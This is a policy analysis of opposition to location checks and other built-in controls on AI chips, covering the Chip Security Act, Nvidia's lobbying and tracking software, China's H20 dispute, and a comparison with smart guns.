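Controls on AI chips have provoked much less public anger than smart guns did. Nobody seems to have boycotted a chip maker for working on them or threatened a dealer for stocking chips that have them. In 2024 the controls were mostly ideas in papers from think tanks such as CNAS, so companies had little to oppose. Then in May 2025, members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would make exporters check where their AI chips end up. Since then, chip makers and their trade associations have lobbied against the bill, and the Chinese government has discouraged companies from buying an Nvidia chip that it suspected of containing a back door.

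The table sorts the main episodes into lost sales, stated threats and lobbying. A threat here means a warning from a buyer, or from a government with power over buyers, that sales may stop. Most episodes involve Nvidia, the American company that dominates the AI chip market. The H20 is a less powerful chip that Nvidia designed for China to stay within US export limits.

| Date | Who resisted | What they did | Kind of resistance |
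|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | China's internet regulator | Summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in the H20 | Stated threat |
| August 2025 | Nvidia | Publicly rejected back doors and kill switches | Lobbying, and reassurance for customers |
| From August 2025 | Chinese officials | Advised companies against buying the H20 | Lost sales, partly for other reasons |
| 2025 to 2026 | Nvidia and several trade associations | Opposed the Chip Security Act in Washington | Lobbying |
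| March 2026 | Semiconductor Industry Association | Called the proposed mechanisms potentially infeasible | Lobbying |
| 2026 | Chinese government | Denounced the bill and two other export-control bills | Diplomatic lobbying |
| From 30 November 2026 | Cloud companies outside the US that must run Nvidia's tracking software | Apparently nothing in public | None known |

### How the bill became milder

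Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist, described his original plan to Reuters in May 2025. Chips would have their location checked whenever they went online, and would not start up without a proper export licence. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* reports two sources' claim that Alphabet already tracks its own AI chips in a similar way to guard against theft. Experts Reuters consulted thought the location check was feasible. Preventing unlicensed chips from starting up would be harder, and Foster still had to discuss with manufacturers how to do it.

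Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, sponsored the *Chip Security Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), which reached the House on 15 May, with Foster and six other members from both parties. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced a Senate version. The only chip control the House bill required was the location check, though exporters would also have had to report credible information that a chip had moved, changed hands or been tampered with.

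The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a marked-up revision from July 2025, still listed stronger controls for the Commerce Department to study. These included "workload verification methods" and ways to change how a chip works if someone has acquired it illegally. Neither was in the version of the bill that Huizenga offered in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

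The table compares that version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), with two earlier versions. The committee version's terms come from Rehman's blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), which quotes the main clauses.

| Provision | May 2025, as introduced | March 2026, committee version | June 2026, defence bill amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
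| Deadline for the first mechanisms | 180 days | One year | One year |
| What counts as a mechanism | Location verification | Signals, inspections, attestations or similar | Signals, inspections, attestations or similar |
| Reports of diversion or tampering | Required | Required | Commerce may require them |
| Study of stronger mechanisms | Due after one year | Due after two years | Due after two years |
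| Stronger mechanisms that Commerce finds appropriate | Commerce must require them | Commerce may require them | Commerce may require them |

Nearly all of these changes favour exporters. Rehman, who has no legal training, assumes that the Semiconductor Industry Association's lobbying produced the longer deadlines. Huizenga partly confirmed this in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), where he said the bill had benefited from "industry feedback" and from the Trump administration's technical help. The White House had its own reason to help, since its AI Action Plan of July 2025 had called for the government to explore location verification.

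The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. Days earlier, US prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro over alleged exports of Nvidia chips to China. ZDNet Korea calls the charges the decisive trigger for the vote. It also describes the bill as light regulation that doesn't force companies to add tracking technology or remote shutdown and lets existing business practices count toward compliance. The unanimous vote is therefore weak evidence that both parties wanted controls inside the chip, though it is good evidence that they wanted to stop smuggling.

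### What would satisfy the law

The June version accepts three main kinds of check. Someone can periodically inspect the site or take an inventory. A company based in the United States, one of its subsidiaries or another organization that Commerce considers reliable can attest that it still has all its chips. Finally, the chip can answer signals from a trusted server at a known place. Commerce would decide which checks to require and could be stricter with some countries and companies than others. If Commerce required only inspections and attestations, an exporter could comply without any governance feature.

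Signals are probably the best of the three. Infobae, citing an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that they are the hardest to evade. It adds that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington, found in September 2026 that they were also the cheapest. Inspectors are easier to fool, as CNAS's example of the shell company in Malaysia shows. Rehman points out that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections rather than surprise ones, so a smuggler with enough warning could do something similar.

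Under its rules of construction, the bill does not direct Commerce to require kill switches, geofencing (which stops a chip from working outside a permitted area), or any other mechanism that could hinder a chip's functioning. Nor does it direct Commerce to require location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. Supporters emphasize these limits. In *The Chip Security Act*, the Foundation for American Innovation accuses opponents of misrepresenting the bill as a call for GPS tracking and kill switches.

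That reply is correct about what the bill requires, but the bill does not rule out a kill switch. Commerce would keep all its other powers over exports, and a future administration might try to use them to demand one. A foreign buyer planning a data centre that will run for years could reasonably want a firmer promise.

The June version also allows Commerce to keep a record of where every exported AI chip is and who is using it. Gun owners have fought for decades against a similar register for guns, and the prospect of one helped turn them against Colt. The idea has attracted little notice in the chip debate, and Rehman complains that the record is only optional.

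Commerce could also waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness, they conflicted with national security, and its other export powers had failed to deal with competing foreign chips. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

### Into the defence bill

Supporters attached the proposal to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. According to a news report reposted as the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026), by mid-July 2026 the proposal was due to go into a package of amendments to the Senate's version, along with two other bills on exports to China. The AI Overwatch Act would limit sales of the most advanced chips to China, and the Match Act would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. But the defence bill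 itself faced strong opposition. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the House passed its version on 22 July by only 219 votes to 206, and that Senate Democrats had blocked debate on the Senate's version over the Iran war and the cost.

A scandal at Nvidia then helped the chip bills. In November its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned for 11 days after reports of a relationship with an executive of Megaspeed, a Singaporean customer that US authorities are investigating over alleged smuggling to China. Some reports described her as a suspected Chinese agent. Beijing called the espionage allegations unfounded, and Megaspeed said it complied with export law. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favours the bills, said siding with Nvidia against Congress would now hurt the White House politically, according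 to The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access*.

On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include the three bills in the negotiated defence bill. He was the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, Eastland reported for Bloomberg, citing people familiar with the talks, who also said the bills had changed very little. The negotiators had not published the final text as of 4 December. According to Eastland, the text is set to require a mechanism for "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which suggests that inspections and inventories still count. The Chip Security Act was likely to become law, but both chambers still had to pass the defence bill and the president had to sign it.

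### Whether chip makers could do it

Three weeks before the committee vote, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the chip industry's main trade group and one that includes Nvidia, had questioned whether the bill would work. In *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), SIA president John Neuffer opposed mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". He also called the features costly and warned that rushing to require them could undermine global trust in American chips.

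Nvidia had said publicly that it could not track its products after selling them, according to PC Gamer's *One US politician wants to add trackers to Nvidia's GPUs*. Foster told MIT Technology Review that in private technical talks the company's representatives said that of course they could do it, though they never put this in writing. Infobae reports that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster's account would embarrass Nvidia, and as a sponsor of the bill he has an obvious interest in showing that it is practical.

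Nvidia's later behaviour supports Foster. By the end of 2025 it had software that could show what country a chip was in, and a year later it was requiring some customers to use it. But this does not prove Neuffer wrong, because he was speaking for many companies, some of which may not have chips that can sign a reply to a server. It is also much easier to write software for a cooperative customer than to build a check that a smuggler with a laboratory cannot defeat. The association had a reasonable case against the bill as introduced, but its case is much weaker against the version the committee approved, because Neuffer objected to mechanisms on the chip and that version could work without them.

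The Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), leaves out what exporters would spend on the mechanisms, so it does not settle whether they would be expensive. The only cost to businesses it counts is that of giving Commerce information when it asks, because federal law does not treat the conditions of an export licence as a mandate. It puts that cost below $214 million a year, the threshold for a major private-sector mandate. It also estimates that Commerce would need about ten more staff, at a cost of $12 million between 2026 and 2031.

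### The other lobbying

Nvidia did most of its lobbying in private. A former congressional staff member who dealt with the company for several months told Reuters that it was considered the biggest opponent of both the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act, although the AI Overwatch Act has nothing to do with location checks. In 2025 Nvidia had also led a successful campaign against the Gain AI Act, which would have let American companies buy AI chips before any went to China. The bill's sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, told Huang at the December hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million fighting it. Because Nvidia opposed limits on its sales even when they did not involve tracking, it may have resisted the Chip Security Act more to protect its business than out of concern about tracking.

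TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, wanted experts to agree on technical standards before Congress legislated, and warned that foreign governments might see location checks as an intrusion on their sovereignty. The Information Technology Industry Council, another group to which Nvidia belongs, argued that Congress should instead give more money and staff to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of Commerce that enforces export controls, according to DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*. The bureau is short of both, but its inspectors would get more done if they knew which chips had gone missing.

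The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* raises the most serious technical objection, which is that any software that reports a chip's location gives hackers another target, and a flaw in it could affect every chip that runs it. The risk depends on the mechanism. A physical inspection adds no code to the chip, and hackers could do less damage with software that can only send a location than with software that can switch the chip off. The June version of the bill does not direct Commerce to require anything that would "meaningfully undermine" a chip's cybersecurity, but someone would still have to test the mechanisms to learn whether they do.

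These groups also predicted that foreign customers would turn to other suppliers, but none of them appears to have named a customer that had said it would, so the warnings count as lobbying rather than threats from buyers. The wider industry was also divided. In June 2026 several companies signed a letter supporting the bill, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. One of them was GeoComply, which sells location checks and could expect to gain customers from the law.

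### China and the H20

The dispute over Nvidia's H20 chip is the closest thing so far to a boycott over chip controls, but the US and Chinese governments drove it. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence to export the H20 to China, and Nvidia said it expected charges of up to about $5.5 billion for stock and orders it could no longer use. In July the US government indicated that it would grant licences. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the chip.

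The regulator relied heavily on American statements. It cited US lawmakers' calls for exported chips to carry tracking functions, and claimed that American experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature. Foster had proposed both functions two months earlier. But the Chip Security Act had not passed, and it concerned future exports. The regulator published no technical evidence that the H20 contained a back door, and no independent researcher is known to have demonstrated one.

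Nvidia denied the claim at once. On 5 August its chief security officer, David Reber, published a statement titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." He argued that hackers would eventually find any secret control and that a kill switch would give them a way to disable important systems. He cited the Clipper chip, which CNAS had also used as a warning even though CNAS supports governance features. Reber accepted software that monitors a chip with the user's knowledge and consent, and compared it with the optional feature that finds a lost phone. Nvidia meant the statement to reassure customers, but also used it to lobby American policymakers against requiring built-in controls.

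Beijing was not persuaded, and in August Chinese officials advised companies against using the H20, especially for government work. Nvidia's H20 sales fell from $4.6 billion in the quarter to April 2025, before the US licence requirement took full effect, to about $50 million in the quarter to October. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that large orders had not materialized because of geopolitical issues and growing competition in China.

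Fear of a back door does not explain all of this fall of about 99%. US export rules had stopped the trade before the Chinese regulator said anything. By the time licences became available again, customers had other reasons to hesitate, since they could not be sure that Washington would keep allowing sales and their own government wanted them to buy Chinese chips.

China's security concern was plausible, because a government that depends on foreign chips cannot easily prove that they have no hidden functions, and politicians in the exporting country were discussing switching them off. The warning against using the H20 for government work also fits a security motive. But officials' later behaviour fits industrial policy better. In September 2025 they reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D, after comparing Nvidia's products for China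 with domestic ones. If back doors had been the only concern, the quality of Chinese alternatives would not have mattered so much.

Chinese buyers seem to have been keener on Nvidia than their government was. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites a Financial Times investigation which found that $1 billion of Nvidia chips had reached China secretly in three months of 2025, and a New York Times report of vendors openly selling banned H100s at a market in Shenzhen. This trade suggests that many buyers wanted Nvidia's chips badly enough to break the law, and that official pressure explains more of the lost H20 sales than a spontaneous loss of trust does. It doesn't show that buyers would have ignored the regulator's warning, because most of it probably took place before the summons and the H100 is much more powerful than the H20.

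Nvidia kept part of the Chinese market, making $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October 2026, according to Eastland. Some of this may have come from products other than AI chips for data centres, since in August the company had described its revenue from Chinese data centres as near zero.

Beijing has also denounced the Chip Security Act, along with the AI Overwatch and Match Acts. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* reports that Beijing sees all three as attempts to turn trade and technology into weapons. Two of those bills would not put any controls in a chip, so Beijing is mostly objecting to American export policy.

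### Nvidia's tracking software

In December 2025, four months after Reber's statement, Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor the performance of their chips across several data centres. It was optional, which made it the kind of tool Reber had distinguished from a hidden control, one that the owner chooses to run. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software could show what country a chip was in, but did not say whether it would help against smuggling.

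Nvidia was reluctant to admit that smuggling was a serious problem. In 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". In October 2026, when MIT Technology Review asked about tracking, Nvidia replied that the known diversion was insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already had.

On 30 November 2026, a week after Huang's return and three days before he was due to testify in the Senate, Nvidia changed course. It announced that "neoclouds" (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence, software that will verify the identity and location of their chips for Commerce Department audits. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the software already covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips. Nvidia will also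 continue to inspect customers' sites after delivery. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the company has not disclosed any penalties for customers that refuse.

This makes Fleet Intelligence a governance feature that some customers cannot decline. It is not secret, and it is not reported to be able to shut down a chip, so Nvidia has not broken its promise about back doors and kill switches. But Reber had defended monitoring software by saying that users consented to it, and that defense is weaker when customers who refuse the software cannot buy from the leading supplier.

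The software should help expose some kinds of smuggling even if smugglers refuse to run it. If a cloud company bought 10,000 chips and quietly sold 1,000 of them, its reports would cover only 9,000, and an auditor could ask to see the rest. This depends on somebody comparing the reports with Nvidia's sales records and checking the company's explanation for any missing chips, since some will always be broken, switched off or in storage. It also depends on the buyer being a neocloud, because a shell company that claims to be some other kind of business might not have to install the software.

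No affected cloud company seems to have objected publicly in the first days after the announcement. *Nvidia to introduce stricter national security and export control programs* (Moran, 2026) names two that the rule might cover, IREN of Australia and Nebius of the Netherlands, and reports that their shares rose about 9% afterwards. Investors evidently did not expect customers to leave in large numbers, but share prices are poor evidence of what the companies think. Both stocks were also already moving sharply for other reasons, having jumped at least 20% the previous Monday on the news of Huang's return.

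The two companies also have reasons to keep any complaints private. They need Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia helps finance them. Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, NBIS And IREN Rally In A ‘Good Day’ For Neoclouds* reports that Nvidia announced a $2 billion investment in Nebius in March 2026 and has an option to invest up to $2.1 billion in IREN. If customers dislike the requirement, they may first show it by ordering from a rival supplier months from now.

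Nvidia had its own reasons to act before Congress did. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* notes that the announcement could address some of the lawmakers' concerns. If Commerce accepts Fleet Intelligence as a security mechanism under the new law, Nvidia can comply using software it has already written, while competitors may have to develop their own.

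### Foster's licensing bill

Foster has said that he will introduce a stricter bill in 2027. Companies would need a licence to operate advanced processors, and each processor would have to verify its licence before connecting. This would revive the part of his May 2025 plan that the Chip Security Act left out. The proposal resembles offline licensing, but a chip that checks its licence when it connects may depend on a server, while an offline design would not.

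Foster's planned bill would let someone other than the owner stop a chip from working. Nvidia rejected that idea in August 2025, and the Chip Security Act deliberately avoids requiring it. By Foster's account, Nvidia privately assured him only about locating chips, so he cannot count on the company to say that disabling them is feasible too. He will probably have a more favourable House, because Democrats take control of it in January 2027, but the 42 members who voted for the Chip Security Act were voting for a bill without remote disabling. Foster's plan will also help opponents of location checks. They could previously only speculate that tracking would lead to a kill switch, but now a sponsor of the tracking bill has announced that he will propose something close to one.

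## What the smart-gun record predicts for AI chips

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of smart guns and AI chips with built-in controls. Critics of chip controls usually cite the Clipper chip instead. *Technologies of Violence*, a Texas Law Review article on gun safety, describes smart guns as having apparent demand and potential supply but no meaningful market. It also warns that lessons from guns apply to other products only if those products resemble guns in relevant ways.

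The most important difference for sales is that people who disliked a smart gun's lock could buy a cheaper, more familiar pistol, while customers who dislike a control on an Nvidia chip have few good alternatives. The smart-gun record therefore gives little reason to expect ordinary customers to abandon chips with built-in controls soon. It gives more reason to worry about the small group of customers whose use is riskiest, and about controls that would let a foreign government switch a chip off.

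### Factor by factor

The last column of the table shows how each factor should change the number of customers who leave, compared with smart guns.

| Factor | Smart guns | AI chips | Effect on customer flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of sellers | Many makers of ordinary handguns | A few designers, most using the same manufacturer | Much less |
| Substitutes | Cheaper, familiar and plentiful | Weaker and scarce | Much less |
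| Old stock | Works for decades | Useful for a few years | Less as time passes |
| Buyers | Millions of individuals | Mostly companies, some of them huge | Less public protest, more private bargaining |
| Who holds the control | The owner | The seller or a government | More |
| Cost of a false rejection | Possibly a life | An audit, or a stalled cluster under licensing | Less for location checks, unclear for licensing |
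| Opponents | Voters | Mainly chip companies and foreign states | Less within the US, more where a state can close a market |

The Smith & Wesson boycott probably cost the company $13 million to $26 million in sales in a year, but gun owners gave up very little, because they could buy a Ruger. Chip buyers have less choice. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, made over 90% of the world's advanced semiconductors as of 2023. A foreign customer who switched from Nvidia to its American rival AMD would still be buying chips that the Chip Security Act covers.

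A rule that binds every exporter on the same date also removes most of the incentive that kept gun makers waiting for a rival to go first in New Jersey. A little of that incentive remains because the committee version of the bill, as Rehman quotes it, directs the Commerce Department to require techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when the bill becomes law. A company that shows it can do more may therefore have to do more. This could explain why Nvidia, by Bill Foster's account, was franker in private than in public. But Nvidia also has a reason to go first if its software becomes the accepted way to comply.

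Old guns are a lasting problem for any smart-gun policy. At 2023 volumes, the industry would need more than nine years to supply one new handgun to each of the country's roughly 75 million gun owners, and their old guns would still fire. Chips age much faster. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* puts their useful life at one to three years, partly because heavy use wears them out and partly because newer chips are so much better. Nvidia's GB200 runs trained models four to five times as fast as its H100.

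That estimate may be too short while chips are scarce. The Institute for Progress (IFP) found that customers had bought few of Nvidia's older Hopper chips since early 2025, but data centres were still fully using the Hopper H200s they already had. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) expects a significant fraction of the world's computing power to remain outside any hardware controls during a substantial transition, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also stresses that new accelerators replace old ones slowly.

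Growth in computing capacity would still shrink the ungoverned share quickly. If total capacity doubled every year and every new chip were governed, ungoverned chips would make up an eighth of the total after three years, even if none of them failed. If capacity grew by 50% a year, they would make up about 30%. Software can also add a location check to some chips already in use, though an owner who wanted to hide a chip's location would presumably decline the update.

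Most buyers of AI chips are companies with no personal attachment to the product. O'Gara and colleagues point out that only a handful of developers work at the frontier, and that each typically uses more than 100,000 advanced chips to train a system. A customer that large can complain to Nvidia directly or design its own chips, so it doesn't need to organize a boycott, and the public may see little sign of a serious dispute.

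Control after the sale is the factor most likely to cause resistance. Some people suspected that somebody else could switch off even a smart gun that obeyed only its owner, and governance features in chips do give an outsider some power, though how much depends on the arrangement. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports location checks, describes a system in which companies do all the checking and tell the government only after they have confirmed a diversion. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recommends that an independent organization certified by the Commerce Department run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. A foreign customer might trust either arrangement more than direct checks by the US government, but Nvidia has a commercial reason not to find missing chips, so the independent operator seems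 better.

False rejections should also cause less fear than they did with guns, at least for location checks. CSIS notes that many data centres have intermittent internet access or none, and that the largest cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once. An honest company's chips will therefore often fail to respond. If this leads to a phone call or an inspection, it is a nuisance. Buyers who accept location checks could still reasonably refuse offline licensing. Under the scheme that the research organization RAND has described, a chip whose licence lapses drops to 1% of its normal performance, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, so a job with one day left to run would need another 100 days.

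### Voters and foreign states

Smart-gun mandates threatened something American voters owned or wanted to buy. The reaction was so strong that even some supporters of the technology, such as Biofire, now oppose mandates. The Trace (2023) reported that Margot Hirsch, whose foundation supports smart-gun developers, also rejects New Jersey's law, including the milder version now in force.

Few American voters have any reason to care about a location check on a chip in a Malaysian data centre. The chip bills also have support in both parties, and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrat poised to become Speaker of the House, promised to work to keep them in the defence bill, according to The Korea Times.

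This could change if controls reached home computers. In August 2026, readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten argued about whether regulating AI chips would lead to surveillance. One said they bought AMD graphics cards partly to avoid Nvidia's limits on cryptocurrency mining, and wanted no outside controls on what their own computer could do. Another replied that the plan under discussion would not affect consumer graphics cards. A few comments are weak evidence of public opinion, but a built-in control had already influenced what the first reader bought. Gamers and hobbyists are the closest equivalent to gun owners because they own the product personally, know a lot about it and talk to each other online. The Chip Security Act does not affect them, but CNAS has suggested that limited controls on consumer chips might be useful if the government restricts their export.

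Foreign governments that object to an American law can tell companies not to buy American chips, as China did with the H20. China now has few purchases left to withdraw. Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from the country and has stopped selling licensed H200s there, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, found that allowing H200 sales did not appear to change China's push to make its own chips. Chinese buyers would probably keep moving to domestic suppliers with or without location checks, so their departure would be poor evidence of the checks' effect. The reaction of US allies would be more informative.

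### Which buyers would leave

An invented example shows which buyers a control might drive away. Of 1,000 buyers, 950 are ordinary companies that mildly dislike the control. Their aversion, measured as the most they would pay to avoid it, is spread evenly from 0 to 10% of the chip's price. The other 50 are evasive buyers, such as smugglers and developers with something to hide, and their aversion is spread evenly from 0 to 100%. A buyer switches to an ungoverned substitute if their aversion is greater than its extra cost, which includes any difference in price and the money value of weaker performance, delays, rewriting software and any legal risk.

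If avoiding the control costs 20% extra, all the ordinary buyers stay, because none would pay more than 10% to avoid it. Of the 50 evasive buyers, only the 10 who would pay less than 20% stay. The seller keeps 960 of its 1,000 customers, or 96%, but loses 80% of the people the control was meant to catch.

| Extra cost of the substitute | Ordinary buyers who stay (of 950) | Evasive buyers who stay (of 50) | Share of all buyers who stay | Evasive share of those who leave |
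|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 475 | 2.5 | 48% | 9% |
| 20% | 950 | 10 | 96% | 100% |
| 80% | 950 | 40 | 99% | 100% |
| −39% (a smart gun) | 0 | 0 | 0% | 5% |

Total sales are a poor guide to whether the control works. A chip maker could truthfully report that almost nobody had left whether the extra cost was 20% or 80%. The share of all buyers who stay is only three percentage points higher at the higher cost, but the share of evasive buyers who stay rises from 20% to 80%.

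A buyer's switch to an ungoverned chip is stronger evidence of evasion when substitutes are expensive. At 20% or 80%, every buyer who switches is evasive. At 5%, more than half of all buyers switch and only one in 11 of those who do is evasive, so switching is hardly suspicious.

Smart guns cost more than their substitutes. A $600 Glock is 39% cheaper than Lodestar's $979.99 pistol, so even buyers who don't object to the lock save money by choosing the Glock, and all 1,000 buyers in the example do. Smart guns will sell only if some buyers actively want the lock. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 do, and the amounts they would pay for it are spread evenly from 0 to 100% of the smart gun's price. Then 122 of them would buy at Lodestar's price, and 80 would buy at Biofire's $1,499, where the Glock is 60% cheaper. A smart gun therefore sells only to people who value its lock by more than the difference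 in price. A governed chip sells even to people who dislike its control, as long as avoiding the control would bother them more.

The extra cost of ungoverned chips also depends on their supply. If suppliers could serve only 10 of the 1,000 buyers, the most determined would outbid the rest until the extra cost reached 80%. With enough chips for 40 buyers, it would settle at 20%. Suppliers would have to serve 500 buyers to bring it down to about 5%, where ordinary buyers switch in large numbers. A small supply of ungoverned chips is therefore enough for most of the evasive buyers, but a rival has to produce on a very large scale to take much of Nvidia's ordinary business. On these figures, the controls are more likely to fail at their purpose than to ruin the companies that sell chips with them.

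The example counts buyers rather than chips, and some evasive buyers may be very large. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that traces illicit networks, describes a $4.6 billion chip importer already under US scrutiny. If each evasive buyer wanted ten times as many chips as an ordinary buyer, the seller would keep only 72% of its sales at an extra cost of 20%.

Companies trying to evade controls can also rent chips instead of buying them. CSIS warned that this made controls on the hardware easy to sidestep. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 addresses part of the problem. According to *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide more than a set amount of remote computing to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. A location check would not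 detect such a customer, because the chip would still be where it was supposed to be.

Aversion may also change with experience. *Technologies of Violence* cites government research in which drivers who had never used a rear-view camera valued it far less than drivers who had. After a few uneventful years of location checks, ordinary buyers could stop caring about them, but one hacked server or wrongly accused customer could raise many buyers' aversion above the 10% assumed here.

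### The forecasts that customers will leave

CSIS and the Center for Data Innovation, another Washington think tank, both expect controls to drive customers to rivals. Castro made the center's case in March 2024 in *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI*. He expected governance features to raise costs without adding anything customers wanted, and he expected users in the United States and abroad to fear that Washington could shut down their computers. He pointed out that Americans worry about Chinese control of port cranes and connected cars, so they should expect other countries to react the same way to American chips.

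Castro's argument is convincing about offline licensing, his main target. It applies much less to a location check that cannot stop a chip from working. He considered a separate proposal to limit how many chips can work together significantly less controversial than licensing.

In a broader forecast that does cover location checks, CSIS expects some governments and companies in Asia, the Middle East and Europe to look for suppliers free of American oversight. It says chip companies in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel could benefit by presenting themselves as neutral, even without better technology.

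It supports the forecast with three precedents. Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered or backed away from buying the American F-35 fighter, partly because of US control through its software. CSIS says foreign companies marketed alternatives to the Clipper chip on privacy grounds. China turned against the H20. These cases show that buyers, or their governments, care who controls a product. But countries that reject the F-35 can choose among several European fighters, and encryption without a back door was easy to find in the 1990s. In China, the government was promoting domestic chips and could put pressure on buyers. None of the three cases shows what customers do when they dislike a control and are free to choose, but have no good substitute.

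The neutral suppliers would also have trouble avoiding US controls. Under the November rule, manufacturers need a US licence to transfer certain advanced chips unless the designer is approved or authorized. According to Holland & Knight's summary, designers based in Israel cannot qualify as authorized and will face immediate disruption unless they already have approval. The summary has no such warning about CSIS's European candidates, so they remain more plausible rivals, though they would still need to make a chip that customers would accept in place of Nvidia's.

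Cost is unlikely to drive customers away. CSIS estimates that Nvidia could write the necessary firmware for under $1 million and run 100 to 500 servers for $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Spread over a million chips, even the higher server cost is $12.50 per chip a year. CSET calls the cost of location checks feasible but "non-trivial", and inspections and compliance staff would add to it. The total would still be tiny compared with the hundreds of dollars that a lock adds to the price of a gun.

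Supporters of governance features also argue that export bans may hurt sales more than the features would. The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook contends that blanket bans drive demand to foreign competitors and encourage companies to redesign their products without American parts. CNAS makes a similar case, and O'Gara and colleagues suggest that reliable checks could let chip makers sell to countries that would otherwise face a ban. The argument has mattered more since November, when the US began requiring licences for many sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates. If Commerce granted licences more readily for governed chips, some buyers there would prefer them. But it has not promised to do so, and having to accept a location check as well as a licence gives customers more reason to choose another supplier.

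### Where an unhappy customer could go

Transformer described the risk of an "international exodus" in 2025, but added that Huawei, the most likely beneficiary, was far behind American companies in quality and scale. Chinese chip makers have sold much more since then, though they still can't supply many customers abroad.

Huawei's chairman, Eric Xu, said in the autumn of 2026 that the company had no plans for a full overseas expansion because its supply of Ascend chips fell far short of Chinese demand, according to World Journal's *華為： AI晶片供需平衡 恐要等到2029年*. He thought the worldwide shortage of AI chips might last until 2029, and longer in China. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* adds that Huawei supplies a limited number of foreign customers. Xu also claimed that Ascend now outsells Nvidia in China. That may well be true, but Nvidia has almost left the market, so higher sales don't show that buyers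 with a free choice would pick Ascend.

Chip prices and supplies fit his account. In August, Liang (2026) reported in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* that Chinese chips still could not fully replace Nvidia's H200. In September, *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (China Economic Review, 2026) cited a Reuters report that Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for its upcoming Ascend 950DT card, 20% to 50% more than two months earlier. Cambricon and two smaller makers had also raised prices.

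The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that AI chips depend on. No Chinese manufacturer can yet make it in volume, and the US bars the three main foreign suppliers from selling it to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*. That could change, since the Chinese memory maker CXMT has reportedly begun trial production of one type and Huawei designs its own, though Huawei hasn't said who makes it.

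The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) estimated that even if Huawei made two million AI chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, which CFR considers very aggressive assumptions, those chips would provide only about 4% and then 2% of the computing power of Nvidia's output. CFR argues for keeping export controls, so it has a reason to stress Huawei's weakness. Xu has a commercial reason to play down that weakness, but he also says Huawei can't meet demand.

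Buyers who evade export controls also seem to rate the Chinese chips as poor substitutes. C4ADS found in September 2026 that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China through universities and Southeast Asia, even though buyers there could lawfully order an Ascend chip. Some may have been unable to get one in time.

The reply to CSIS is therefore strong for now, but it depends on a shortage that may end. If Xu is right about 2029, foreign customers could have a real choice only two or three years after location checks become compulsory. Some who had put up with the checks might then leave, and CSIS's forecast would come true later than expected.

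### What would prove these predictions wrong

Nvidia's total sales will not show whether built-in controls drive customers away. In March 2026 IFP quoted its chief executive as saying "we are going to be short", with demand for at least $1 trillion of its newest chips through 2027. If one customer leaves during a shortage, another takes its place.

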